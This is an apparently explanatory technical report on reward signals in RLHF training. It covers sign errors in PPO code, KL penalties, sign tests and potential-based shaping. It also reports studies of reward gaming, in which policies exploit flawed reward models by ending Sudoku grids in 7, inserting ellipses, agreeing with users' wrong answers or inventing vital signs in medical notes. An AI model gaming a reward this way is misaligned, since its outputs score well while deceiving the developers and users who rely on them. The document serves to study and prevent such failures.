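| r + β KL | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| −r + β KL | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With β = 0.1, the bonus for gibberish would be too small to decide the choice of a single token, but the KL term accumulates over the whole continuation, which was 24 tokens long in the sentiment task. The reward model scores the continuation only once. If the policy had to choose at each step between a token with a probability of 49.5 percent and one with a probability of 1 percent, gibberish would gain 9.4 points over fluent text. The reward model's scores would rarely differ enough to offset that, because Ziegler and colleagues had scaled them to a standard deviation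 of 1 on the reference policy's text.

Removing the penalty was enough to ruin the text, even when the reward had the correct sign. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using a reward from an automatic sentiment classifier, and one of the samples they print contains the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

Only the second row of the table matches the 2019 policy's output, which makes the published explanation confusing. If the bug had reversed both terms of the formula, the result would be the fourth row, and the text would have been gibberish. If "the reward" meant only r, reversing it alone would give the second row, so the remark that this usually produces incoherent text would be wrong. The explanation makes sense if "the reward" meant the total, R. Negating R gives −r + β KL, which produces gibberish, and a further sign change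 in the KL term turns this into −r − β KL. This reading is an inference, but it fits both the wording and the output.

The KL penalty may also have made the fault harder to see. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hold the KL divergence near 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Their rule could raise β by up to 2 percent per update when the divergence was too high. If only the reward is reversed, giving −r − β KL, a higher β still pulls the policy back, so the divergence looks normal on a chart. With a reversed KL term, a higher β pushes the policy further away, which makes the rule raise β again, up to doubling it every 35 updates.

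### Between the score and the optimiser

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's 2019 code and describes how the code processes a score from the reward model. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm that updates the policy. The code multiplies the score by one constant and adds another, so that scores on the reference policy's text have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It replaces the score with −1 if the continuation has no full stop in the right place. It then combines the score with the KL term for each token, rescales the rewards, computes advantages and "whitens" these by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The policy's loss also needs a minus sign, because optimisers minimise.

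A sign check must therefore cover both the first and last numbers in this chain. In the counting task, if a batch contains each digit once after 7, scored by the sound model, and the policy still equals the reference policy, the scores have a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Whitening turns the correct token's score into +3.0 and each wrong token's into −0.33. The batch must contain both correct and wrong tokens, because if it held only two wrong tokens, with scores of −2 and −2.5, whitening would correctly give the first a positive number.

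The order of the steps also matters. If the code reversed the reward after inserting the −1, a continuation without a full stop would receive +1, a standard deviation above average.

The sign of the KL term also differs between algorithms. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert points out that PPO subtracts the term from the reward, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, adds it to the loss. Both discourage the policy from moving away from the reference model, but a programmer who moves the term between the reward and the loss has to change its sign.

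Published formulas are not a safe guide because they can contain sign errors. Ziegler and colleagues define the reward model's loss as the average log-probability of the labeler's choice, but leave out the minus sign. Minimising that expression as written would train the reward model to give the preferred continuation the lowest score. Hugging Face's explanation adds β times the KL term to the score, where the 2019 paper subtracts it. The reproduction's learning curves closely match OpenAI's, so this error is probably only in the explanation.

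Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, list more than 20 details from their reproduction of OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts. Their reward models output a number at every token, but training constrains only the number at the end token, a special symbol that closes the response. The numbers at other tokens are almost always negative and are not valid scores. In one example, the end token has a score of 0.65, the question mark before it 0.24, and the word before that −1.83, so reading the score two positions too early would reverse its sign.

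Their code locates the end token by finding the first padding token and stepping back one position. Padding tokens are filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length. Many projects use the same symbol for padding and the end token. The search would then stop at the end token, and stepping back would return the question mark's 0.24. Huang and colleagues give a different reason not to share the symbol. The training code ignores padding, so a policy trained this way may never learn to stop.

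They give any response without an end token a score of −1. This is a penalty only if finished responses score above −1. One of their example summaries, from a model before reward training, ends properly and scores −3.42, so a response without an end token would have scored higher.

A KL penalty can become a bonus even when every sign in the code is right. The true KL divergence is never negative, but training code estimates it from the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities on generated tokens. This estimate can go wrong if the generator does not sample from the policy's full distribution. Suppose the generator blocks the end token for the first 20 tokens of a response. The policy can put 90 percent of its probability on the blocked token, where the reference policy puts 1 percent. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, each generated token contributes log(0.10 / 0.99),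 or −2.29, to the estimate. With β = 0.05, subtracting these negative numbers adds 2.3 points to the reward over the 20 tokens, even if the text does not improve. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* notes that such a flaw can be much easier to exploit than the reward is to learn, and recommends generating without a minimum length or any restriction to the most probable tokens.

### An end-to-end test

A short training run can test the whole chain at once. The developer trains a tiny policy on the counting task for a few steps, using the same code as the full-size run, and measures how often it picks the correct token. The first run should take its reward directly from the rule, +2 for the correct digit and −2 for the others, and the second should use the learned reward model. If the first run passes and the second fails, the fault is in the reward model or its labels.

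The table shows the probability of 8 after 7 for a policy that starts with all ten digits equally likely. It assumes exact gradient steps, a learning rate of 1 and no KL term.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 10% | 14% | 22% | 38% | 64% | 83% |
| Reversed sign | 10% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

Real training code estimates the gradient from samples, so batches need to be large enough to include the correct digit. At the start of training, ten samples per context would miss it 35 percent of the time, while a hundred would almost never miss it. The developer should also read the digit's probability directly from the policy instead of relying on the average reward, because the reward the optimiser receives still rises when its sign is reversed.

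This run cannot detect a reversed KL term. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so the divergence is at its minimum and has no gradient. Later, a reversed term would push the policy away from equal probabilities and raise the correct token's probability even faster.

To fix this, the developer does a second run with all scores set to zero and the policy starting away from the reference policy, for instance with 50 percent probability on one digit and the rest spread evenly. With β = 1 and the same learning rate, one step should reduce the KL divergence from 0.51 to 0.23. If the KL term has the wrong sign, the divergence rises to 0.88. Together, the two runs identify each combination of signs.

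| Quantity maximised | First run: correct token | Second run: KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| r − β KL | more likely | falls |
| −r − β KL | less likely | falls |
| r + β KL | more likely | rises |
| −r + β KL | less likely | rises |

Testing only one-token answers would still miss errors in where the score is placed, because without padding the last column of a batch is always the last generated token. Lambert lists confusing these two positions among the common "silent bugs", in which training runs normally but the policy learns the wrong thing. The first run should therefore also include answers of one to five digits, each followed by an end token and padding. If the score is placed on a padding token that the loss ignores, the policy receives no information about the rule, and the probability of the correct digits stays roughly the same. This should count as a failure, just as a fall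 in that probability does.

### Current advice

A run with the 2019 fault would look healthy on several of the charts that practitioners now watch. Lambert describes a good run as one where the average reward climbs steadily and the KL divergence rises gradually to between 2 and 5. A policy trained on −r − β KL can show both patterns if the chart plots the reward after the reversal. The reward model's raw score would fall, so both the raw score and the reversed reward are worth recording. Lambert also advises testing on held-out benchmarks and reading sample outputs during training, and reading the samples would have exposed the 2019 fault. His debugging checklist for PPO does not include a run on a task with a known answer.

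Developers also can't count on gibberish to alert them to a reversed reward. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, includes recent recipes that set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.001 or zero. Some of these recipes reward a correct final answer instead of a style. Most models can produce a fluent wrong answer with little change from their starting behavior, so reversing such a reward would probably give readable text even with no KL penalty.

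Since a refactor caused the 2019 fault, comparing the code before and after the change would also have been a direct way to find it. Hugging Face used this method for its reproduction. The team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's original program, along with measurements from the first two passes of training, and compared its own code against them. They found that two libraries' versions of the Adam optimiser behaved differently, and that one had moved the policy about six times as far as the other in approximate KL divergence. A reversed sign would have been far easier to spot, since every nonzero reward in the saved batch would have had the opposite sign.

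## Sudoku continuations and the failure of accurate reward models

Even when the code has no sign errors, a policy can go wrong because of errors too rare to affect the reward model's test accuracy. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. A valid Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid in which no row, column or 3-by-3 block contains the same digit twice. They wrote each grid row by row as a string of 81 digits, gave a generator the first 36 to 80, and had it write the rest. A short program can check whether the finished grid is valid, so they knew the true success rate throughout training.

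The reward came from a small classifier, not from that program. The classifier, which is the reward model here, was trained on labelled grids to estimate the probability that a grid is valid, and its natural zero point is a probability of one half. The generator, which is the policy, has only 43,000 parameters. It first learned to imitate example grids, and then Pang and colleagues trained it on the classifier's reward with a KL penalty. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different flaw in the classifier's training data.

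### 500 wrong labels in a million

In one run, the classifier's data consisted of 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Five hundred of the grids labelled valid were actually invalid, and they represented a rare kind of text that annotators consistently misjudge. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

The classifier agreed with 99.3 percent of the labels in a test split of 50,000 grids. Pang and colleagues then gave it 1,000 full-length invalid grids that ended in 7, and it accepted all of them. It rejected another 1,000 that ended in 7 but had fewer than 81 digits, so it had at least learned that a grid must be complete.

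The test split could hardly have revealed the fault, because it came from the same million examples. It would have contained about 25 of the mislabelled grids, and since their labels were also wrong, the reward model would have been marked correct for accepting them. Correcting those labels would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

During policy training, the average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85 percent of the generated grids ended in 7, but the share of valid grids never reached 15 percent. A generator that only imitated the 500,000 positive examples, including the 500 wrong ones, completed 74.7 percent of its grids correctly. The same wrong labels therefore harmed the generator far more through the reward than through imitation.

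### A bottom row without repeats

Another run used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones drawn at random, all correctly labelled, but the invalid grids were too easy to recognise. Nine random digits are all different only about once in 1,070 draws, so 99.9 percent of the invalid grids had a repeated digit in the last nine cells, which form the bottom row. A program that checked only that row would have been about 99.95 percent accurate, compared with the classifier's test accuracy of 99.9 percent.

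The generator's mistakes did not look like random grids. The table gives the counts for the first 1,500 steps of policy training, with the classifier's average reward in brackets.

| | Valid grid | Invalid grid |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat in the last nine digits | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |
| No repeat in the last nine digits | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |

Of the outputs without a repeat in the bottom row, 92.8 percent were invalid. The average reward was above one half in every group, even for invalid grids with a repeat, so a sign check on these outputs would have failed badly. Among invalid grids, the average reward was 0.313 higher for those without a repeat than for those with one. It was only another 0.016 higher for valid grids, so the generator could gain about twenty times as much reward from removing repeats in the bottom row as from correcting everything else.

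### Grids that end in 1

For the last run, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids that all ended in 1. They made the invalid grids by swapping digits in valid ones between 1 and 20 times. These were much harder to classify than random grids, but the data contained no information about grids ending in any other digit.

The classifier reached 96.5 percent accuracy on a test split in which every grid also ended in 1. It accepted 1 of 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in another digit. In policy training, the average reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10 percent of the outputs were valid.

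If the sampled grids resemble those in the test split, most of the 3.5 percent of test errors must have been valid grids that the classifier rejected. Accuracy counts these the same as invalid grids that the classifier accepted, but the policy only loses a reward when a valid grid is rejected, whereas it can learn to produce invalid grids that are accepted.

### Why policy training enlarges a rare error

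Test accuracy weights an error by how often it occurs in the test data. Policy training changes how often it occurs, because the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(score / β). Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work through a simple case. A policy starts with a small share ε of bad outputs, and the reward model scores these γ points above the good ones. In the notation used here, the share of bad outputs after training is

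ε × exp(γ / β) / (1 − ε + ε × exp(γ / β))

If ε is 0.1 percent and γ is 0.5, the share grows to 13 percent with β = 0.1, to 96 percent with β = 0.05, and to nearly 100 percent with β = 0.01. These are the three values of β that Pang and colleagues tried on Sudoku.

The formula does not fully explain the grids ending in 7, because valid grids should also score close to 1. A final 7 adds little reward when the generator already completes a grid correctly. The generator probably learned to end grids in 7 because this is much easier to learn than a valid completion. A valid completion can require 45 digits that fit every row, column and block, and the imitating generator failed at this about a quarter of the time. A 7 in the last cell earns the reward whatever the earlier digits are. Since the same weights produce every completion, a change learned on hard grids can also affect completions of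 easy ones.

Pang and colleagues set out to show that reward gaming can happen in text generation. They say it need not happen in every setting, and they leave open how easily it arises. Their models were also tiny. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums of decimal numbers, and planted errors in the program that checks the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely affected the final result, because a policy cannot learn to cause random errors.

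Errors tied to a particular word had very different effects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent when the program accepted any output containing "Certainly", compared with 85.6 percent for a correct checker. Once nearly every output contained the word, right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent as the model started writing Python-like code followed by an invented result.

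Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model produces the pattern before training and whether outputs with the pattern tend to be correct. In their experiments, rare patterns associated with wrong answers mostly faded. The final 7 was also rare and associated with wrong answers, yet it became dominant. This may be partly because the Sudoku runs lasted many thousands of steps and theirs about 500, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

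They also found that a checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. One faulty checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the true value. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it led to worse final results. The one-sided checker probably pushed the model towards consistently over- or underestimating.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming exercises whose unit tests accept some incorrect programs, and locates these gaps before training. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out tests, and that the wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common over 800 steps. They conclude that the damage depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error.

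### Test grids that would have exposed the faults

A few extra test grids would have been enough in each case. For the wrong labels, the developer needs invalid grids ending in 7, labeled by the rule instead of the annotators. Only one in 2,000 grids in the test split was of this kind. About one in nine random invalid grids ends in 7, so a fresh sample of 30 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one.

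Random grids would not have exposed the classifier that relied on the bottom row, because the bottom row of a random grid almost always repeats a digit. The developer needs nearly valid grids. Swapping two different digits in a valid grid always makes it invalid, and about 80 percent of these swaps leave the bottom row without a repeat. For the classifier trained on grids ending in 1, the missing cases are invalid grids that end in any other digit.

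These tests are obvious to anyone who knows the fault, but a tester who doesn't has little reason to single out the last cell or the digit 7. The tester also can't score every case, as is possible with the 100-cell counting table, because the 81 cells can be filled in about 2 × 10⁷⁷ ways. The person who builds the training data often writes the tests too, and is then likely to overlook the same cases in both.

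A tester can avoid this problem by using a symmetry of the rule. Swapping two digits throughout a grid, so that every 1 becomes a 7 and every 7 becomes a 1, never changes whether the grid is valid, so the classifier's output should not change either. The swap would turn an invalid grid ending in 1 into an invalid grid ending in 7, and the classifier with the wrong labels would reject the first but accept the second. The same swap would expose many of the errors of the classifier trained only on grids ending in 1. The tester has to know that the digits are interchangeable, but does not have to suspect any particular digit.

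A tester can also sort one large sample by every simple feature. There are 729 combinations of a cell and a digit, and each occurs about 1,100 times in 10,000 random invalid grids, so the 7 in the last cell would stand out in a table of acceptance rates. Pairs of cells already give 262,440 combinations, however, and a search through single cells or pairs might miss the repeat in the bottom row, which involves nine cells at once.

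### Ellipses in translation

Pang and colleagues found a similar fault in natural language, with a reward for translating Chinese into English. In an existing data set, experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation. A classifier trained on these marks scored each token for being free of error, and a translation's reward was the sum of its token scores.

The experts had left 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, presumably rightly, since an ellipsis in those translations usually had a reason to be there. But the classifier also gave ellipses a reward close to 1 during policy training, and the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 after imitation training and never exceeded 21.0 in any run with the learned reward.

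Since a token's score cannot be negative, an added ellipsis can raise the total by almost a full point. This is the length problem described earlier for rewards summed over tokens. A test on the experts' translations would not reveal it, because the classifier has the right sign for nearly every ellipsis there. To detect it, the developer would need pairs of translations that differ only in an ellipsis inserted where the Chinese text gives no reason for one.

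The paper also defines this reward in two opposite ways, first as the score for a token in an error-free span and later as the probability that the token is an error. Only the first definition fits the results, since experts rarely marked ellipses as errors and the reported reward for ellipses was close to 1.

In other runs, different words became common. One was "conduct", which made up 0.01 percent of the tokens in the data and had no error mark in about 95 percent of its occurrences. After training, the model wrote that "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". In another run, the phrase was "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that if a developer banned one such word, the model would switch to others, perhaps less noticeable ones.

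They also found summarization and translation examples that the reward model's training data didn't cover, as with some of the Sudoku grids. The classifier that judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles was trained on no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After the summarization model was trained on the classifier's scores, more than 90 percent of its summaries had at most two tokens. For German-to-English translation, they used BLEURT, a learned measure of quality whose training data contained very few repetitive translations. For long source sentences, translations in which over 40 percent of the three-token sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, while those with under 20 percent scored 42.3. As training continued, the average BLEURT score rose, but the translations of long sentences became more repetitive.

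### Staying close to the reference policy

Pang and colleagues discuss a stronger KL penalty as one remedy but did not test it fairly on Sudoku. They chose the penalty weight β that gave the highest reward from the classifier, and this method favours policies that exploit the classifier. In the translation runs with BLEURT, however, repetition remained a problem even with a large β.

They name two further limits. First, the reference policy may itself be poor, for instance when there are too few good examples to imitate, and a strong penalty then limits how much the trained policy can improve. Second, developers cannot choose β by looking at the learned reward, because its accuracy is in doubt, so they need another evaluator. Sudoku's rule can serve as that evaluator, but most text has no equivalent.

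Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. When they measured actual reward models, the errors looked light-tailed. The Sudoku classifier's errors cannot be heavy-tailed, because its output lies between 0 and 1, but they were still enough to ruin the generator.

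A different penalty may work better than KL when errors are extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares KL with penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which can respond more strongly to large increases in an output's probability. In an experiment with deliberate attacks on the reward model, the score from a separate, trusted reward model rose sharply and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

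### Fresh labels

The other main remedy is to collect new human labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Pang and colleagues call this effective but expensive, particularly when the annotators must be bilingual or professional translators. It also depends on the new labels being right. If the same annotators again accept invalid grids ending in 7, more labels will only reinforce the error.

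Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy of fresh labels over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers, so the experiment does not test the effect of consistent human mistakes. With only one round, the large model's score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but with fresh labels it stayed positive at the same distance. Improvements became small after about three rounds, and some reward gaming remained after the fourth with every method.

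Retraining the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the safest option, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had learned to exploit an error.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model on the existing labels, with more weight on outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but it would not have repaired two of the Sudoku classifiers. One had no training grids that end in 2 to 9, and reweighting cannot add them. The other was trained on 500 wrong labels, which would have counted for more as the generator wrote more grids ending in 7.

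The choice of outputs to label also matters. If the imitating generator ended its grids in 7 as often as its training data did, a developer would have to label about 1,000 of its outputs to find one ending in 7. After policy training, 85 percent of the outputs end in 7, so the first few labels would reveal the problem. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose sampling from the policy that the flawed reward would produce, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs.

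They tried this on trivia questions where the user first states a wrong answer and the reward model scores agreement more highly. The language model was wrong 3.1 percent of the time before training, and optimising the flawed reward raised this to 37.7 percent. Using 256 labels on the original model's outputs still left the error rate above 33 percent, while the same number of labels on outputs chosen by their method brought it down to 2.1 percent. They calculated the optimal policy exactly, which was possible because each question had only two permitted answers.

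In a second experiment, models wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The reward model gave high scores to complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs. With eight labelled notes from the original model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent during training. With eight notes chosen by the paper's method, it fell to 1.0 percent. Another language model provided the labels because no physicians were available to review thousands of notes.

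When a trusted checker is too slow or expensive to use at every step, developers can use it at some steps. Egashira and colleagues found that switching to the correct checker once every ten steps largely restored learning when the trigger was "Certainly". With "python", accuracy still collapsed, and they had to use the correct checker every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

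## Planted subsequences and the sign each token should get

The Sudoku classifiers judged whole grids, so that experiment did not depend on the score of any single digit. Checking the signs of individual token scores requires deciding which sign each token should have. This is easiest to examine in a task where a policy writes a short sequence and earns a reward of 1 if the sequence contains a hidden target, called a planted subsequence, and 0 otherwise.

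The program that looks for the target gives one result for the whole sequence. To score single tokens, a developer can compare the sequence with the target position by position and label each token correct or incorrect. Alternatively, the developer can score each token by whether it raises the policy's chance of success. This is the advantage, one of the four zero points described earlier.

### A target of two tokens

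Suppose the target is 3 followed by 1, the vocabulary is the ten digits, and the response is two tokens long. A policy that picks each digit uniformly at random succeeds 1 percent of the time. Once it has written a 3, its chance of success is 10 percent, so the advantage of that 3 is 0.10 − 0.01 = +0.09. Any other first digit makes success impossible, so its advantage is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01.

After a 3, the digit 1 completes the target and has an advantage of 1 − 0.10 = +0.90, while each of the other nine digits has −0.10. After a wrong first digit, the response has already failed, so every second digit has an advantage of 0, including 1, which matches the target at that position.

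The table adds two better policies. One picks the correct next token half the time, and the other always completes the target if that is still possible.

| Token | Compared with the target | Uniform policy | Correct half the time | Always completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 as first token | correct | +0.09 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Any other first token | incorrect | −0.01 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 1 after 3 | correct | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0 |
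| Any other token after 3 | incorrect | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 1 after a wrong first token | correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other token after a wrong first token | incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the last column is certain to succeed from the start, so a correct token cannot improve its chances. A reward model that learned these advantages perfectly would never give a positive score. A developer who expected correct tokens to score above zero would reject the model, even though it ranks the correct token first wherever success is still possible.

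As with outcome labels, the answer key has to match the training labels, so the 1 after a wrong first digit should score zero only if the model was trained on advantages. The check also needs a tolerance around zero, because a network rarely outputs exactly 0 and its training targets are usually estimates. For example, a developer who samples 100 responses from the uniform policy has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes, and would then record an advantage of 0 for a wrong first digit instead of −0.01.

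When the response is one token longer than the target, the advantages of a perfect policy no longer distinguish a good first token from a bad one. If the policy writes three tokens and the target may start at either of the first two, a 5 in first place does not rule out success. A 3 in second place then has an advantage of +0.09 under the uniform policy. But a perfect policy, which always completes the target when it can, still succeeds after any first digit, so every first digit has an advantage of 0 under that policy.

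### Correct tokens that lower the chance of success

In the (3, 1) task, a correct token never has a negative advantage. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) constructs a task in which it can have one. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the policy writes two tokens, each 1 or 2. The program accepts "1 1" after either prompt, and "2 2" only after prompt 1. Writing "1 1" always succeeds, so 1 is the correct token at each step.

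Suppose the policy picks 1 with probability p at each step, regardless of the prompt. If its first token is 1, it succeeds with probability p. If its first token is 2, it succeeds only if the second is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p) / 2. The correct first token, 1, is therefore the better choice only when p is greater than 1/3. With p = 0.2, the policy succeeds 20 percent of the time after writing 1 and 40 percent of the time after writing 2. Its average success rate is 36 percent, so the correct first token has an advantage of −0.16.

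Barzilai and colleagues prove that training on the final result then makes the success rate approach 100 percent if p starts above 1/3, and 50 percent if p starts below 1/3. A reward model could predict every advantage accurately at the start of training and still help the policy settle on the worse answer. Position labels would have avoided this, which is a reason to use the rule itself as the answer key when one is available.

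The example works only if the policy ignores its prompt. After prompt 2, the correct first token has an advantage of +0.16 even with p = 0.2. A policy that treated the two prompts differently could therefore learn "1 1" after prompt 2, and after prompt 1 the program accepts either answer. In the paper's model of training, the policy chooses among fixed skills by position in the sequence, so it cannot treat the prompts differently.

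An advantage can also have the right sign but be too small to measure. In another task from the same paper, the policy decides in turn whether each of d binary digits belongs to a hidden subset, and the answer is the parity of the digits it chose. Any wrong subset gives the right parity half the time, so a correct decision helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct. If the policy decides at random, a correct decision raises its chance of success from 50 percent to 50 percent plus 2⁻ᵈ, which is about 50.1 percent for ten digits. At that length, a developer would need about two million sampled completions of each choice for the difference to reach two standard errors. A reward model trained on a few hundred completions would mostly learn signs that are due to chance.

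Tasks are much easier than parity when each mistake independently lowers the chance of success. If every wrong step halves that chance, getting a step right instead of wrong doubles it, however many steps there are. For parity, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the response's length, but Barzilai and colleagues prove that under conditions like these it grows roughly with the square of the length.

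### Different signs with the same best policy

A token-level check can also fail because someone has moved reward from one token to another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is harmless. Give each state s, which here means the prompt and the tokens so far, a number Φ(s), called its potential. When a token takes the policy from state s to state s′, add to its reward

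F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other addition can change them, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

With γ = 1, each intermediate potential is added at one token and subtracted at the next, so only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. Klassen's (2016) slides explaining the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include the condition that the potential of the end state must be 0 in this case. The total reward for every response to a prompt then changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). As shown earlier, this constant does not affect the optimal policy, even with a KL penalty.

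In the (3, 1) task, suppose the original reward is 1 for the token that completes the target and 0 for every other token. The next table shows two ways of shaping this reward. All potentials are 0 except the one for the state after a first token of 3.

| Token | No shaping | Potential after 3 is +1.5 | Potential after 3 is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 as first token | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Any other first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
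| 1 after 3 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Any other token after 3 | 0 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Any token after a wrong first token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "3 1" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for any other response | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a potential of +1.5, the policy gets most of its reward early, and the correct final token has a negative score. With a potential of −0.5, the correct first token scores below every wrong one, so even pairwise accuracy on first tokens would be zero. The best response and its lead over the others are the same in all three columns.

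Advantages are also a shaped reward, with the value function as the potential. In the earlier table of advantages, the total for "3 1" is 0.99 under the uniform policy, 0.75 under the policy that is correct half the time, and 0 under the one that always completes the target. Under each policy, every other response has a total exactly 1 point lower. This holds even if the value function is inaccurate, because the guarantee applies to any potential.

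For token sequences, a developer can test whether shaping explains why some token scores have the wrong sign. Only one series of tokens leads to each state, so if two sets of token scores have totals that differ by the same amount for every complete response to a prompt, one set is a shaped version of the other. The potential at each state is the difference accumulated so far minus the difference at the end. To run the test, the developer can add up the token scores of each complete response, subtract the total for one fixed response to the same prompt, and compare the result with the true difference in reward between the two responses. The (3, 1) task has only 100 responses to test.

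Position labels of +1 and −1 fail this test. The total is 2 for "3 1", 0 for the 18 responses with one matching token, and −2 for the remaining 81, although all 99 responses other than "3 1" earn no reward. This does no harm here, because "3 1" still has the highest total, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for other tasks.

Klassen's slides describe a 1998 experiment that shows what can go wrong without a potential. A learner on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A potential based on the distance to the goal would have penalised it for every metre it rode away. Similarly, a bonus of 1.5 for every 3 in the two-token task would give "3 3" a total of 3 points and "3 1" only 2.5. The shaped version subtracts the bonus at the next token, so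 a second 3 brings no net gain.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. Shaping can still affect how quickly a policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that estimate each action's value, shaping has the same effect as changing the starting estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, but a bad one adds errors to the starting estimates that the learner has to correct.

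The guarantee holds only if the training code credits each token with all the rewards that follow it. In that case, the sum of rewards from state s onwards changes by −Φ(s), which is fixed before the policy picks its next token, so the comparison between possible tokens stays the same. If the code credited each token only with its own score, a potential of −0.5 would teach the policy to avoid 3. Clipping can also break the guarantee. If the code replaced negative scores with 0 in the column with a potential of +1.5, the policy would learn to write 3 but would have no reason to follow it with 1. If a reward model fails at the token level but passes on totals, its developer should check how the training code uses the scores before accepting or rejecting the model.

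### Advantages under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, used a planted subsequence to study which step scores help a policy learn. They argue for scoring a step by its advantage, which is how much it changes the expected result, instead of by the expected result after it. The expected result also depends on how promising the response already was. In their example, a search that selects steps with the highest expected results keeps one that lowered the chance of success by 5 percentage points and discards one that raised it by 20, because the second started from a worse position.

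A step's advantage is the change in the chance of success when a separate policy, called the prover, takes over after the step instead of before it. Advantages computed from completions by the policy being trained would add nothing, because standard training on the final result already uses them. Adding α times those advantages to the expected result only multiplies the average update by 1 + α, as a larger learning rate would.

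The experiment used a vocabulary of 15 tokens and responses of up to ten tokens. A response earned 1 if it contained the target "3 6 0 3 5" and 0 if not. The policy was a network with three layers of 128 units. It first imitated 3,200 samples from a weak hand-written policy, then trained in batches of 64 responses. In one condition, the signal for each token was the expected final result, and the other condition added the prover's advantage for that token with equal weight.

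The prover was also a hand-written program. If the latest k tokens matched the first k tokens of the target, it gave the correct next token a weight of γ and all others the same weight. (This γ is not the discount factor.) If each of the 14 other tokens had a weight of 1, a prover with γ = 10 would pick the correct next token 42 percent of the time. The network first imitated samples from the same kind of program with γ = 5, which would pick the correct next token 26 percent of the time and complete the target in about 0.5 percent of its responses. Most batches of 64 responses would then contain no successes, so the network would have nothing to learn from in those batches when only the final result counts.

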